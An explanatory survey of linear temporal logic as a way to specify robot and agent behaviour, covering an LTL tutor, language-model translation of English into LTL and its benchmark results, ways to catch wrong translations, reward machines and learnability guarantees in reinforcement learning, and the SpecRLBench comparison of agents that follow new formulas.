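*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online training tool that grew out of these surveys. The tutor generates a formula and an English description of it, and offers wrong answers that each correspond to a known misunderstanding. For instance, it deletes a G from the formula to test whether the learner leaves out "always". A learner who picks a wrong formula sees a trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas, the wrong one or the right one. After at least five wrong answers, the tutor also explains the learner's most likely misunderstanding in general terms, and it chooses later questions to match.

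By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong. The missing "always" was again the most common problem, accounting for 29 per cent of the errors. Measuring how much people learn from the tutor would require testing them before and after they use it.

### Translation by language models

If writing specifications is the hardest part, a language model could do it. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. A program generated 897 different formulas at random, and rewriting some of them in an equivalent form brought the total to 1,475. For each formula, the program produced a literal English sentence and three language models each paraphrased it, which gave 5,900 sentences. Five models then translated the sentences back into LTL, with or without a few examples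 in the prompt. A translation was correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. The last two columns show the same models' results on the requirements of an older benchmark, VLTL.

| Model | New benchmark, no examples | New benchmark, examples | VLTL, no examples | VLTL, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
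| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 69.0% |

Accuracy fell with larger formulas, more deeply nested temporal operators, and larger automata. The length of the English sentence mattered much less. A short sentence with a complicated condition is therefore likely to be harder than a long list of simple conditions.

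Earlier work on VLTL reported accuracies of 95 to 100 per cent. Bayat and colleagues point out that VLTL contains only 43 formula templates, which its makers filled with different propositions and paraphrased. For example, "Every request is eventually granted" and "every message is eventually delivered" both become G(a → F b), so a system that has learned this pattern can translate both. Testing on many such sentences measures how well a system handles new wording, but not new logic. The repeated templates cannot fully explain the high accuracies, however, because the five newer models scored only 62 to 76 per cent on the VLTL requirements. The prompts or the wording of the requirements may also have affected the scores.

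The scores on the new benchmark also need careful interpretation. The researchers inspected every paraphrase that no model had translated correctly, and rewrote 29 per cent of all paraphrases because of errors or unclear wording. This raised the average score by about ten percentage points. Language models had therefore often distorted a sentence's meaning just by rewording it. The corrections could only raise the scores, because nobody inspected the paraphrases for which at least one model's translation had been scored as correct.

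Random formulas can also be stranger than anything a person would want from a robot, with up to ten propositions and nine nested temporal operators. But the task was no easier when the abstract propositions were replaced with coloured regions that a simulated vehicle had to visit or avoid. Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48 per cent of these instructions correctly. For the correctly translated instructions that the software could handle, it found a controller in 97 per cent of cases, and all of these controllers satisfied their formulas.

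Real requirements have simpler logic but looser wording. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), six models each translated 15 sentences from software documents five times, choosing the propositions themselves. The researchers judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. GPT 5.2 scored much higher here than the later GPT-5.4 did on the random formulas, so the choice of test can matter more than the choice of model.

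The hardest sentence was short. It allowed manual override except under two conditions, which I will be *e* and *h* in the formulas below. Models translated it correctly only 17 per cent of the time. In one typical attempt, *a* stood for an active automatic mode and *p* for permission to override:

G((*a* and not *e* and not *h*) → X *p*).

This formula permits override when neither exception applies. When *e* or *h* is true, the "if" part is false, so the formula requires nothing and allows override in the cases where the sentence forbids it. The formula looks convincing because it repeats every part of the sentence in order.

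The models also made mistakes with the propositions. Some introduced "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as separate propositions instead of using one and its negation, so the logic allows both to be true at once.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports much lower scores. Quansah and Bonnah trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 180,000 requirements from 13 fields, including aviation and medical devices. It produced the reference formula or an equivalent one in 27.8 per cent of test cases. General models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored at most 15 per cent. The trained model's score fell to 19.3 per cent without definitions of the propositions.

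Smaller models are useful to organizations that cannot send confidential requirements to an outside company, because they can run on local computers. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. It blocks output that breaks the grammar of LTL, gives the model similar sentences with their translations as examples, and sends any remaining syntax errors back to the model. On the paper's own set of 70 sentences, this raised the best model's score from 68.5 to 78.6 per cent, and a weaker model's from 7 to 40 per cent.

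On 36 difficult sentences from an older tool, nl2spec, the best model reached 75 per cent accuracy. But some of the stored examples had the same structure as 15 of the test sentences, and without those examples its accuracy fell to 50 per cent. This rose to 64 per cent when Andresel and colleagues also accepted other reasonable readings of the English.

Some of these apparent errors are therefore disagreements about what the English means. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could apply when both are false or when at least one is. "Every request is followed by a grant" leaves open whether the grant may come in the same step. A stronger model cannot determine which reading the speaker meant if the sentence allows both. The stored examples can set a convention, since changing the formula attached to an example changed how the model translated similar sentences, but this means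 that whoever chooses the examples decides how the robot interprets other people's ambiguous instructions.

### Catching a wrong translation

A program can reject some bad formulas without knowing what the user wanted, by checking that at least one trace satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. In Quansah and Bonnah's tests, such checks and a grammar check together caught 28 per cent of the errors. The other 72 per cent were formulas that passed these checks but had the wrong meaning. In a sample of these, the most common fault was putting an operator in the wrong place, such as writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). The second most common was confusing "until" with similar operators.

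Checking several requirements together can reveal more. Andresel and colleagues gave their tool three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model translated the second as "there are no requests", which contradicts the third, and the checker reported a conflict. The original requirements also conflicted, so a user would still have to work out which conflict came from the translation.

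Only the user can judge whether a formula matches what they intended. Bayat and colleagues therefore use fixed rules to translate the formula back into English, and ask the user to approve the translation before the software builds a controller. They leave evaluating this step to future work. The closest test with people is the experiment by Siu and colleagues, in which the English format did not significantly improve accuracy.

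A literal translation may not help, as "until" shows. The desk owner's formula becomes "the robot does not shred until there is permission". An owner who would accept a run in which they never give permission will probably think this sentence allows it, and approve a formula that forbids it. A more useful translation would add that the owner has to give permission at some point.

A language model can write a freer explanation, and Newcomb and Ochoa found such explanations helpful when reviewing difficult formulas. They also recommend a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. But a model that has misread a sentence may explain its misreading fluently. Quansah and Bonnah write that people found their system's explanations fluent and accurate, but give no figures.

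Letting users correct a translation piece by piece can make it more accurate. The nl2spec tool shows which part of the sentence produced which part of the formula, so a user can repair one part and leave the rest. Andresel and colleagues cite its results on the 36 difficult sentences. With the Codex model, accuracy was 58 per cent with examples in the prompt and 86 per cent with user corrections. With GPT-3.5, corrections raised accuracy from 47 to 58 per cent. The method works only if the user can recognize when a part is wrong.

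Judging example traces is easier for people, and both surveys that used traces suggest they are fairly good at it. The 27 people who taught a robot arm to set a table also judged examples, accepting or rejecting the arm's runs without reading a formula. But the choice of trace is crucial. Of the three traces in the earlier table, only the one with two flashes distinguishes the wrong formula from the correct one.

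A program could find such traces by comparing several translations of the same sentence, much as Roy and Huang's learner compares its candidate formulas. For most of the sentences in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, every model produced at least one correct formula in five attempts, so the candidates would usually include a correct one. But four of the six models never produced a correct formula for the sentence about manual override, and comparing candidates cannot reveal a mistake that they all share.

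*Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières) presents a program that shows users how a changed preference would alter an agent's behaviour. The user starts with an existing policy and adds one or more LTLf formulas. The program rewards the agent separately for following the original policy and for satisfying each formula, then returns several policies that balance these aims differently.

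In one example, a simulated waiter serves two tables, waits until both are dirty, and then clears them. The user asks that both tables never be dirty at the same time. The program returns the original policy and an alternative that clears the right table before serving the left one and finishes two steps sooner. In another example, the user wants the agent to collect a treasure and to stay away from cliffs, but the treasure lies next to a cliff. The program returns one policy for each wish but no policy that satisfies both, so the user learns that the wishes conflict.

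Lequen and colleagues describe LTLf as more readable than reward functions, but they tested their method only in two simulated grid worlds, without participants. Their paper also contains the kind of error such a tool should catch. They describe a reward machine that penalizes an agent for spending two steps in a row beside a cliff, and give its formula as G(not safe and X(not safe)). This formula requires the agent to be beside a cliff at every step. No finite trace can satisfy it, because X requires a next step and the last step has none. Adding "not" directly after the G would correct it.

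Watching the agent's behaviour would expose this error at once, because the agent could never satisfy the formula. Formulas that are too lenient are harder to catch this way, and successful demonstrations cannot refute them. A robot with the faulty override formula could pass every demonstration where neither exception occurs.

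## How does an agent learn to satisfy a specification, and what can be guaranteed?

Once people have settled on a specification, an agent has to learn to follow it, usually in an environment whose transition probabilities nobody knows. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts the traces satisfying it.
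2. Form the product of the environment and the automaton.
3. Attach rewards to the product's transitions so that a high total reward roughly corresponds to acceptance.
4. Run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the product.

The word "roughly" in step 3 hides most of the theoretical difficulty.

### Learning on the product

Q-learning, a common choice for step 4, keeps an estimate *q(s, u, a)* for every environment state *s*, machine state *u* and action *a*. The estimate is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each move, the program adjusts it:

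*q(s, u, a)* ← *q(s, u, a)* + α [*r* + γ max *q(s′, u′, a′)* − *q(s, u, a)*].

The maximum is over the next actions *a′* and is omitted if the move ends the episode. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. If the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of states, the estimates lead to an optimal policy in the limit.

This procedure wastes experience. Suppose the office robot walks into the office without coffee. It learns that the move earns nothing, but not that the same move would have completed the errand if it had been carrying coffee, even though the reward machine already contains this information. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore have the agent work out what would have happened in each of the other machine states after every real move, and update those estimates too. They call these cases counterfactual experiences.

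In their grid-world experiments, α was 0.5, γ was 0.9 and every estimate started at 2, which is too high and so encourages the agent to try actions it has not tested. With these settings, a robot without coffee that steps down from (4,5) to the office at (4,4) for the first time updates two values:

| Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward | New estimate for moving down from (4,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
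| start (real) | start | 0 | 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2) = 1.9 |
| has coffee (imagined) | done | 1 | 2 + 0.5 × (1 − 2) = 1.5 |

The correct value in the second row is 1, so the robot's estimate has moved halfway to it without the robot having held a cup. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy, because the imagined moves follow the same probabilities as the real ones. The guarantee would fail if carrying a full cup made the robot slip more often and the environment's state left out the cup.

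How much the extra updates help depends on the task. In one test, a simulated running robot earned a reward for each lap between two points. With counterfactual experiences, it learned to complete about nine laps per episode, while the ordinary method was still no better than random after 30 million steps. In another test, the robot had to pass a series of points and earned a reward only at the last one. Experiences imagined from a different machine state seldom included a reward, and the extra updates helped only in some runs.

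Toro Icarte and colleagues did better on that task with a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, such as "get coffee", and another policy that chooses among them. The method often learns faster but can settle on worse behaviour. For example, the policy for getting coffee heads for the nearest coffee machine, even if a slightly more distant one is on the way to the office.

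### Rewards before the end

If a machine gives a reward only on delivery, the agent has nothing to learn from until it delivers something by accident. A robot that picks among four directions at random has a 1 in 256 chance of making the four right moves in a row, and about a one in a million chance of making ten. Even after a success, the agent's value estimates improve slowly. If they start at zero, the first delivery raises only the value of the last move. The move before it gains no value until a later run reaches the square where the last move was made.

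Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the reward machine alone. They calculate the value each machine state would have if the agent could trigger any label at will, and use the negative of that value as the potential. For the coffee errand with γ at 0.9, the potential is −0.9 for "start", −1 for "has coffee", and 0 for the two states that end the episode.

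| Machine transition | Ordinary reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in "start" | 0 | 0.09 |
| "Start" to "has coffee" | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in "has coffee" | 0 | 0.1 |
| "Has coffee" to "done" | 1 | 1 |
| "Start" to "failed" | 0 | 0.9 |
| "Has coffee" to "failed" | 0 | 1 |

The discounted extra rewards total 0.9 in every complete run, even though breaking a decoration now brings a reward of 0.9 or 1. On the four-move errand, the extra rewards are 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first move receives 0.9 at once, and one that wanders forever without coffee receives 0.09/(1 − 0.9). The totals match because consecutive potentials cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Since every run gains the same amount, the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for potentials in general in 1999.

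The cancellation requires complete runs. If the trainer stops every run after ten moves and treats this as the end, wandering earns only about 0.59, while breaking a decoration still earns 0.9. An agent that has not yet found the coffee would then earn more by breaking a decoration. In the experiments, shaping helped Q-learning in grid worlds, with and without counterfactual experiences, but did not help in continuous environments.

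*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) derives the intermediate rewards from the formula itself. In its version of LTLf, every proposition has a value between 0 and 1. The operators combine these values as in STL robustness, except that "not" subtracts the value from 1. A quantitative reward monitor stores the smallest and largest values so far in registers, so it can give a reward at every step.

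One of the tasks is to balance a pole on a cart. The proposition "balanced" has the value 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at a lean of about 12 degrees. At 3 degrees, an ordinary monitor would count the pole as balanced, whereas the quantitative one gives 0.75. If the pole once leans 9 degrees, the value of G balanced drops to 0.25 and cannot rise again.

The agent therefore needs to observe the monitor's registers. Otherwise it cannot distinguish between two upright poles when an earlier wobble limits the reward for one of them to 0.25, and the reward is history-dependent again. Adalat and Belardinelli's product includes the monitor's states but not its registers.

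Unlike potential-based shaping, graded rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.9 for each time step it spends one move away from the charger and 1 when it arrives, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, waiting beside the charger forever yields a return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while arriving yields 1. The best policy therefore never arrives, which violates the formula F charger. Continuing the episode after arrival would fix this example, because staying at the charger would then yield 10.

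Adalat and Belardinelli compared yes-or-no monitors, quantitative monitors and each environment's handwritten reward on 12 tasks. Quantitative monitors led to higher average task completion than yes-or-no monitors on 11 of them. The gap was largest for swinging up a two-part pendulum (94.8 against 4.8 per cent). The exception was a walk across a frozen lake (59.0 against 62.2 per cent), which contradicts their summary that quantitative monitors always match or beat yes-or-no monitors. Handwritten rewards did better than quantitative monitors on nine tasks. The comparison somewhat favours quantitative monitors. In the pole task, for instance, "task completion" is the average of the same two graded propositions that the monitor rewards.

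### Why most formulas come without a guarantee

A learner that is guaranteed to converge in the limit may still have a poor policy after a week of training. A stronger guarantee is that the learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. PAC learners exist for discounted rewards.

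*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has a PAC learner that works in every environment if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number *H* such that the first *H* steps of any trace settle whether the trace satisfies it. "Coffee now and at the next step" is finitary, with *H* = 2, but F coffee, G(not decoration) and the desk owner's (not shred) U permission are not.

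A small example shows why. A robot stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to its charger, and the other to a cellar it can never leave. Each attempt to open a door succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise the robot stays in the corridor. The formula is F charger. Always trying the charger door satisfies the formula with probability 1, however small *p* is, while always trying the cellar door satisfies it with probability 0.

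The learner does not know whether the charger is on the left or the right. Until a door opens, the learner's experience is the same in both possible buildings. For any policy, the chances of success in the two buildings add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both. A learner that has seen no door open will therefore fail at least half the time in at least one of the buildings.

The chance that no door opens in *N* attempts is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Half of this must be no more than δ, which gives

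*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*).

With δ at 0.1, the learner needs at least about 160 attempts if *p* is 0.01, about 1,600 if it is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if it is one in a million. This minimum grows roughly as 1/*p*, even though the building always has three states and two actions. So no number of samples computed in advance from the building's size, ε and δ is enough for every *p*, whether or not the formula is polynomial.

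For other formulas that are not finitary, Yang and colleagues use a similar pair of environments with different labels. They look for a loop that gives one verdict if repeated forever, but where a different continuation can reverse that verdict after any number of repetitions. For G(not decoration), the loop is a stretch in which nothing breaks. However long it has lasted, a decoration may still break, and whether one does depends on a rare transition.

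### Why a better reward does not help

Discounted rewards have PAC learners, but a formula can't always be translated into a discounted reward when the transition probabilities are unknown. Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation works for "eventually". In some environments, every discounted reward machine rewards the wrong policy more for some values of these probabilities.

Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 when a robot reaches its charger. A shortcut gets the robot there in one move with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps it. The safe route leads to a waiting room, from which the robot gets through to the charger with probability 0.01 at each step, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. The safe route is therefore better under the specification F charger ("eventually reach the charger"). But with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the safe route's expected discounted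 reward is only 0.08, compared with 0.9 for the shortcut. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the safe route's value to 0.91 and corrects the ranking. If the probability of getting through is actually 0.001 per step, that value drops to 0.50 and the ranking is wrong again.

Several methods for LTL are proven to learn an optimal policy once a discount factor or similar parameter is close enough to 1. But how close it has to be depends on the probabilities the agent is supposed to discover, so in practice people choose a large value without knowing whether it is large enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* adds that the rewards in earlier methods are often too inflexible to encourage exploration, and proposes a more general product with adjustable rewards and discounting.

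Alur and colleagues trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. A small error in the estimated probabilities leads to only a small loss under a discounted reward, but it can lead to a total loss under "always". A robot that believes a certain way of walking never breaks anything expects to satisfy G(not decoration) with probability 1. If the true chance of breakage is 0.0001 per step, the robot will get through 1,000 steps without breaking anything about 90 per cent of the time, but the probability that it never breaks anything over an endless run is 0. Alur and colleagues use this to prove separately that safety formulas have no PAC learner.

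Long-run average reward works better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le and colleagues, 2024) translates LTL objectives into average rewards, which settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. The paper then uses the translation to answer a second open question, showing that an algorithm can learn LTL objectives in the limit. The reward machine needs the environment's states as input as well as the labels, so a designer cannot write it once and reuse it in every building. The paper's learning result also gives no bound on how long learning takes.

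*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a more informative algorithm for "eventually" objectives. PAC learning becomes possible once the learner knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, so the algorithm guesses it. In stage *k*, it sets the guess, ε and δ all to 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 on. Once ε is also smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any approximately optimal policy is exactly optimal. Only finitely many stages fail, because the failure probabilities δ have a finite sum. With probability 1, the algorithm therefore reaches a stage after which it returns only optimal policies. Nobody can tell from the samples alone when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

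### What the ways round change

Changing the objective or assuming more about the environment can recover a guarantee. The table shows how changing the objective affects the value of always trying the charger door in the corridor. Always trying the cellar door is worth 0 in every case.

| Objective | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F charger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charger within 100 attempts | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
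| Charger, discounted with γ = 0.99 | 0.917 | 0.091 | 0.001 |

A deadline makes the formula finitary. If *p* is 0.001 and the user accepts an error of 0.1, the best policy succeeds before the deadline less than 10 per cent of the time, so even choosing the cellar door counts as nearly optimal. The learner no longer has to find the right door, because the objective now barely distinguishes between the doors.

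This is exactly right for a promise with a due date, because a late delivery breaks the promise anyway. It suits prohibitions less well, because "no broken decorations in the next 10,000 steps" does not cover step 10,001. Using LTLf does not by itself set a deadline. `F office` on a finite trace is finitary only if the trace has a fixed maximum length.

Discounted versions of the logic replace the deadline with weights that gradually shrink, so later events count for less. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator applies for a random number of steps, with the same chance of expiring at every step. If the average is 100 steps, a decoration that breaks after 1,000 steps matters about 0.00004 times as much as one that breaks at the start. This is reasonable for an owner who may replace the robot next month, but not for one who meant "never", because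 the agent will accept late harm in exchange for a small early gain.

If people know a lower bound on the transition probabilities, a learner can offer a guarantee without any change to the preference. For example, if the maker of the doors certifies that each attempt works at least one time in 100, the learner can calculate how many attempts it needs. The guarantee holds only if the certificate is correct. People can often give such a bound for a machine's ordinary behaviour, but rarely for its faults, which are what safety formulas are usually about. Yang and colleagues also mention learners that stop after a given time and report the ε they have reached. These learners need no assumptions, but the reported ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

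Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, identify a much wider class of learnable objectives. An objective assigns a score to every endless run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number *H* such that any two runs with the same first *H* steps have scores within ε of each other. It is computable if a program can approximate the score as closely as desired from a finite beginning of the run. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous. F charger is not uniformly continuous, because two runs can agree for any number of steps and still score 1 and 0.

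A discounted reward machine qualifies because late rewards add little to the score. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first 66 steps determine the score to within 0.01. Geometric LTL also qualifies. So does at least one of the methods whose parameter has to approach 1, if that parameter is held fixed, but the guarantee then applies to the discounted substitute rather than the LTL formula the user wrote.

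Computability is sufficient but not necessary for learning. The 2023 definition of PAC learning no longer requires a polynomial number of samples. The proof treats every history of *H* steps as a separate state, so it shows that a bound exists but does not provide a practical training method.

### Ordinary environments

The 2021 theorem is about the worst possible environment. In OfficeWorld, every move is deterministic, so *p* is 1 and the agent can learn what a move does by trying it once. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, existing algorithms learned near-optimal policies for the equivalent of F charger, but needed more samples as *p* fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Alur and colleagues point out that methods for LTL work well in practice, even in continuous environments, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. An agent may also find the best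 policy long before anyone can certify that it is the best.

The theorem also does not make finitary formulas easy to learn, because a polynomial bound can be very large and the learner still has to find the reward. Most trained agents today use neural networks instead of a table of estimates, and the proof that Q-learning converges does not apply to them, so a finitary specification removes only one of the obstacles to a guarantee.

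The corridor is most relevant to rare events that matter a great deal. If a robot has completed 1,000 independent runs without breaking anything, its true failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent, since a robot with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of such a record. Similarly, if the desk owner refuses only one request in 1,000, an agent needs on the order of 1,000 requests to encounter a refusal. Adding refusals to the training runs reduces that number, but this works only for rare events that the designer has thought of.

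## How well do trained agents follow specifications in benchmarks and on robots?

Theory guarantees little for most formulas, so researchers have to measure how well trained agents follow them. Most earlier studies trained an agent on one fixed formula, or tested it in one environment or a few similar ones. SpecRLBench, the benchmark that Guo and colleagues published in April 2026, tests whether agents can follow formulas they did not meet in training. It has 19 variants of three simulated environments:

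- In LetterWorld, an agent moves around a grid on which each of twelve letters appears twice.
- In ZoneEnv, a robot drives or walks among blue, green, magenta and yellow regions.
- In the arm environment, a robot arm with seven joints reaches into some coloured regions of the space around it and stays out of others.

A typical instruction is

(not (green or yellow)) U (magenta and ((not green) U blue)).

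It tells the robot to reach magenta without touching green or yellow, and then to reach blue without touching green.

### How an agent takes in a new formula

An agent that has to follow many formulas needs the current one as part of its input. The benchmark compares five ways of providing it:

- **LTL2Action** (2021) gives the policy everything that remains of the formula. It treats the formula as a tree of operators and propositions, encodes the tree with a neural network, and updates it by progression. Once the robot has reached magenta, only (not green) U blue is left.
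- **GCRL-LTL** (2023) searches the formula's automaton for a good sequence of subgoals, such as magenta and then blue. A policy that has learned to reach single goals then works through the sequence.
- **RAD-embeddings** (2024) converts the automaton itself into a list of numbers for the policy. A separate network learns this conversion beforehand from many combinations of automata.
- **DeepLTL** (2025) also extracts a sequence of subgoals, but its policy receives an encoding of the whole sequence and can prepare for later subgoals.
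- **GenZ-LTL** (2025) gives the policy only the current subgoal, here "reach magenta, avoid green and yellow", and treats the avoidance as a hard constraint.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) argues that attending to one subgoal at a time can be short-sighted, as with the robot that heads for the nearest coffee machine. Its method turns the automaton's transitions into short logical conditions and gives them to the policy.

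### Finite tasks

Each agent trained for 15 million steps. The table shows the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, followed by the percentage that violated it. "Familiar" formulas come from the training distribution, and "new" formulas come from outside it.

| Method | LetterWorld, familiar | LetterWorld, new | ZoneEnv, familiar | ZoneEnv, new | Arm, familiar | Arm, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
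| LTL2Action | 59 / 13 | 1 / 23 | 58 / 21 | 4 / 40 | 37 / 13 | 0 / 53 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 / 7 | 66 / 10 | 85 / 9 | 63 / 11 | 90 / 10 | 82 / 17 |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 / 8 | 79 / 11 | 92 / 6 | 69 / 15 | 96 / 1 | 75 / 2 |
| DeepLTL | 83 / 3 | 70 / 3 | 84 / 9 | 71 / 13 | 98 / 1 | 95 / 2 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 / 0 | 94 / 0 | 98 / 1 | 96 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The remaining runs reached the time limit. On new formulas in LetterWorld, LTL2Action wandered until time ran out in 76 per cent of runs.

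The new formulas are similar in kind to the training formulas and use the same letters and colours, but they are longer, requiring five visits instead of two or three. This suits GenZ-LTL, whose policy doesn't take the formula's length as input. Each stage is still a "reach this, avoid that" task, as in training. The other methods have to process a tree, an automaton or a sequence larger than those they trained on.

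Short-sightedness did not slow GenZ-LTL much here. Its successful runs on new LetterWorld formulas took 13.1 steps on average, compared with 14.3 for DeepLTL. These averages can mislead because they exclude failed runs. LTL2Action had the lowest average on familiar LetterWorld formulas, at 6.5 steps, but it completed only 59 per cent of its runs, probably the easier ones.

The four researchers who created the benchmark also developed GenZ-LTL, in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025). They used the other teams' official code and gave all five methods networks of the same size, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

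### Tasks without an end

For tasks that go on forever, the benchmark has three families of formulas. Response formulas require one visit to lead to another, recurrence formulas require visits again and again, and persistence formulas require the robot to settle in a region for good. All of them also name places to avoid. One of the response formulas for LetterWorld is

G F a and G(a → (F(b and F c) and ((not d) U e))) and G(not (f or g or h or i)).

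The agent has to keep returning to *a*. After each visit to *a*, it must go to *b* and later to *c*, and must stay off *d* until it reaches *e*. It must never touch the last four letters.

An endless run satisfies the formula for these tasks only if it keeps visiting an accepting state of the automaton forever. No experiment can run that long, so Guo and colleagues report no success rate. They report the violation rate and a score, which is the average number of visits to an accepting state in runs without a violation. The table gives the violation rate first, then the score.

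| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, response | 47%, 6.2 | 21%, 26.0 | 1%, 60.5 |
| LetterWorld, recurrence | 56%, 2.2 | 37%, 13.0 | 3%, 49.5 |
| ZoneEnv, response | 44%, 30.4 | 32%, 43.9 | 5%, 55.8 |
| ZoneEnv, persistence | 23%, 2,048 | 17%, 7,039 | 4%, 8,042 |
| Arm, response | 20%, 9.6 | 6%, 9.4 | 1%, 13.1 |
| Arm, persistence | 18%, 1.9 | 3%, 0.8 | 0%, 1.0 |

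Violations and scores need to be read together. A robot that stands still far from every forbidden region has no violations, and an unsafe robot can score high because the average leaves out its worst runs. Scores are comparable only within a row, because a robot that has settled in the right region can add a visit at every step. The arm's persistence scores of about 1 suggest that it hardly stayed in its region, even though GenZ-LTL never broke a safety rule there.

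The violation rate also leaves out unmet obligations that have no deadline. If an agent must eventually reach *b* after visiting *a* but never does, its score is lower but no violation is counted. A low violation rate in this benchmark therefore shows that an agent avoids forbidden places, but gives little evidence of whether it meets its obligations.

### Harder formulas, harder sensing and several robots

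Guo and colleagues found that success fell for LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL as the number of visits in a sequence rose from two to ten. LTL2Action and DeepLTL also succeeded less often when they could choose between letters at each stage, presumably because the formulas looked less like those in training. This choice should make a task easier, and it often shortened the successful runs. When formulas listed more letters to avoid, violations rose substantially for every method except GenZ-LTL, which had the fewest violations but completed fewer tasks.

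These tests add propositions to the formula, but each one already occurred in training. Following a formula with a proposition that never occurred in training is a separate problem, which Guo and colleagues list as open.

Success also fell and violations rose when the regions moved, when the robot used a camera instead of a laser range sensor, and when it could see only part of its surroundings. A four-legged robot did worse than a simple rolling one. The arm did worse when the formula covered the whole arm as well as the gripper.

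For the tests with two robots, Guo and colleagues reused policies trained for a single robot and added a central coordinator to track the formula. The tests ignored collisions. On cooperative tasks, such as both robots being in the blue region at the same time, GCRL-LTL succeeded in 44 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 51 per cent and GenZ-LTL in 69 per cent. No method violated the formula in more than 4 per cent of runs, so most failures were again timeouts. Because the robots cannot communicate, they cannot satisfy some formulas, such as one that requires a robot to wait until the other has finished part of its job. A rule that one robot may shred papers only after another has obtained permission is of this type.

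### Other uses of automata in training

Two recent methods change where the reward comes from. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, replace the people in RLHF with an automaton, which ranks pairs of runs by a score. In the simpler version, the score is

*w*ₛ × (subgoals completed in order) − *w*_d × (distance to the next subgoal),

where *w*ₛ is much larger than *w*_d. With weights of 100 and 1, a run that completes two subgoals and ends five squares from the third scores 195. It ranks above a run that completes one subgoal and ends right beside the second, which scores 99. Only the order matters to the reward model.

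The method was tested on six simulated tasks, including a dungeon where the agent needs a key, a sword and a shield before it meets the dragon. One version of the method learns the reward once, and the other keeps refining it as the policy improves. In a hill-driving task and a warehouse task, both versions earned more reward per training step than every alternative, including a reward machine. In the four grid worlds, the version that keeps refining the reward was the most efficient in two and competitive in the other two.

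The comparison is not quite even, because the reward machine gave no information about distance. It gave a reward of 1 for each step of progress through the automaton and subtracted 0.1 per move. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the distance term rather than from learning by comparison. The rankings contain only what the automaton's designer put there, so the method cannot discover a preference that the designer forgot.

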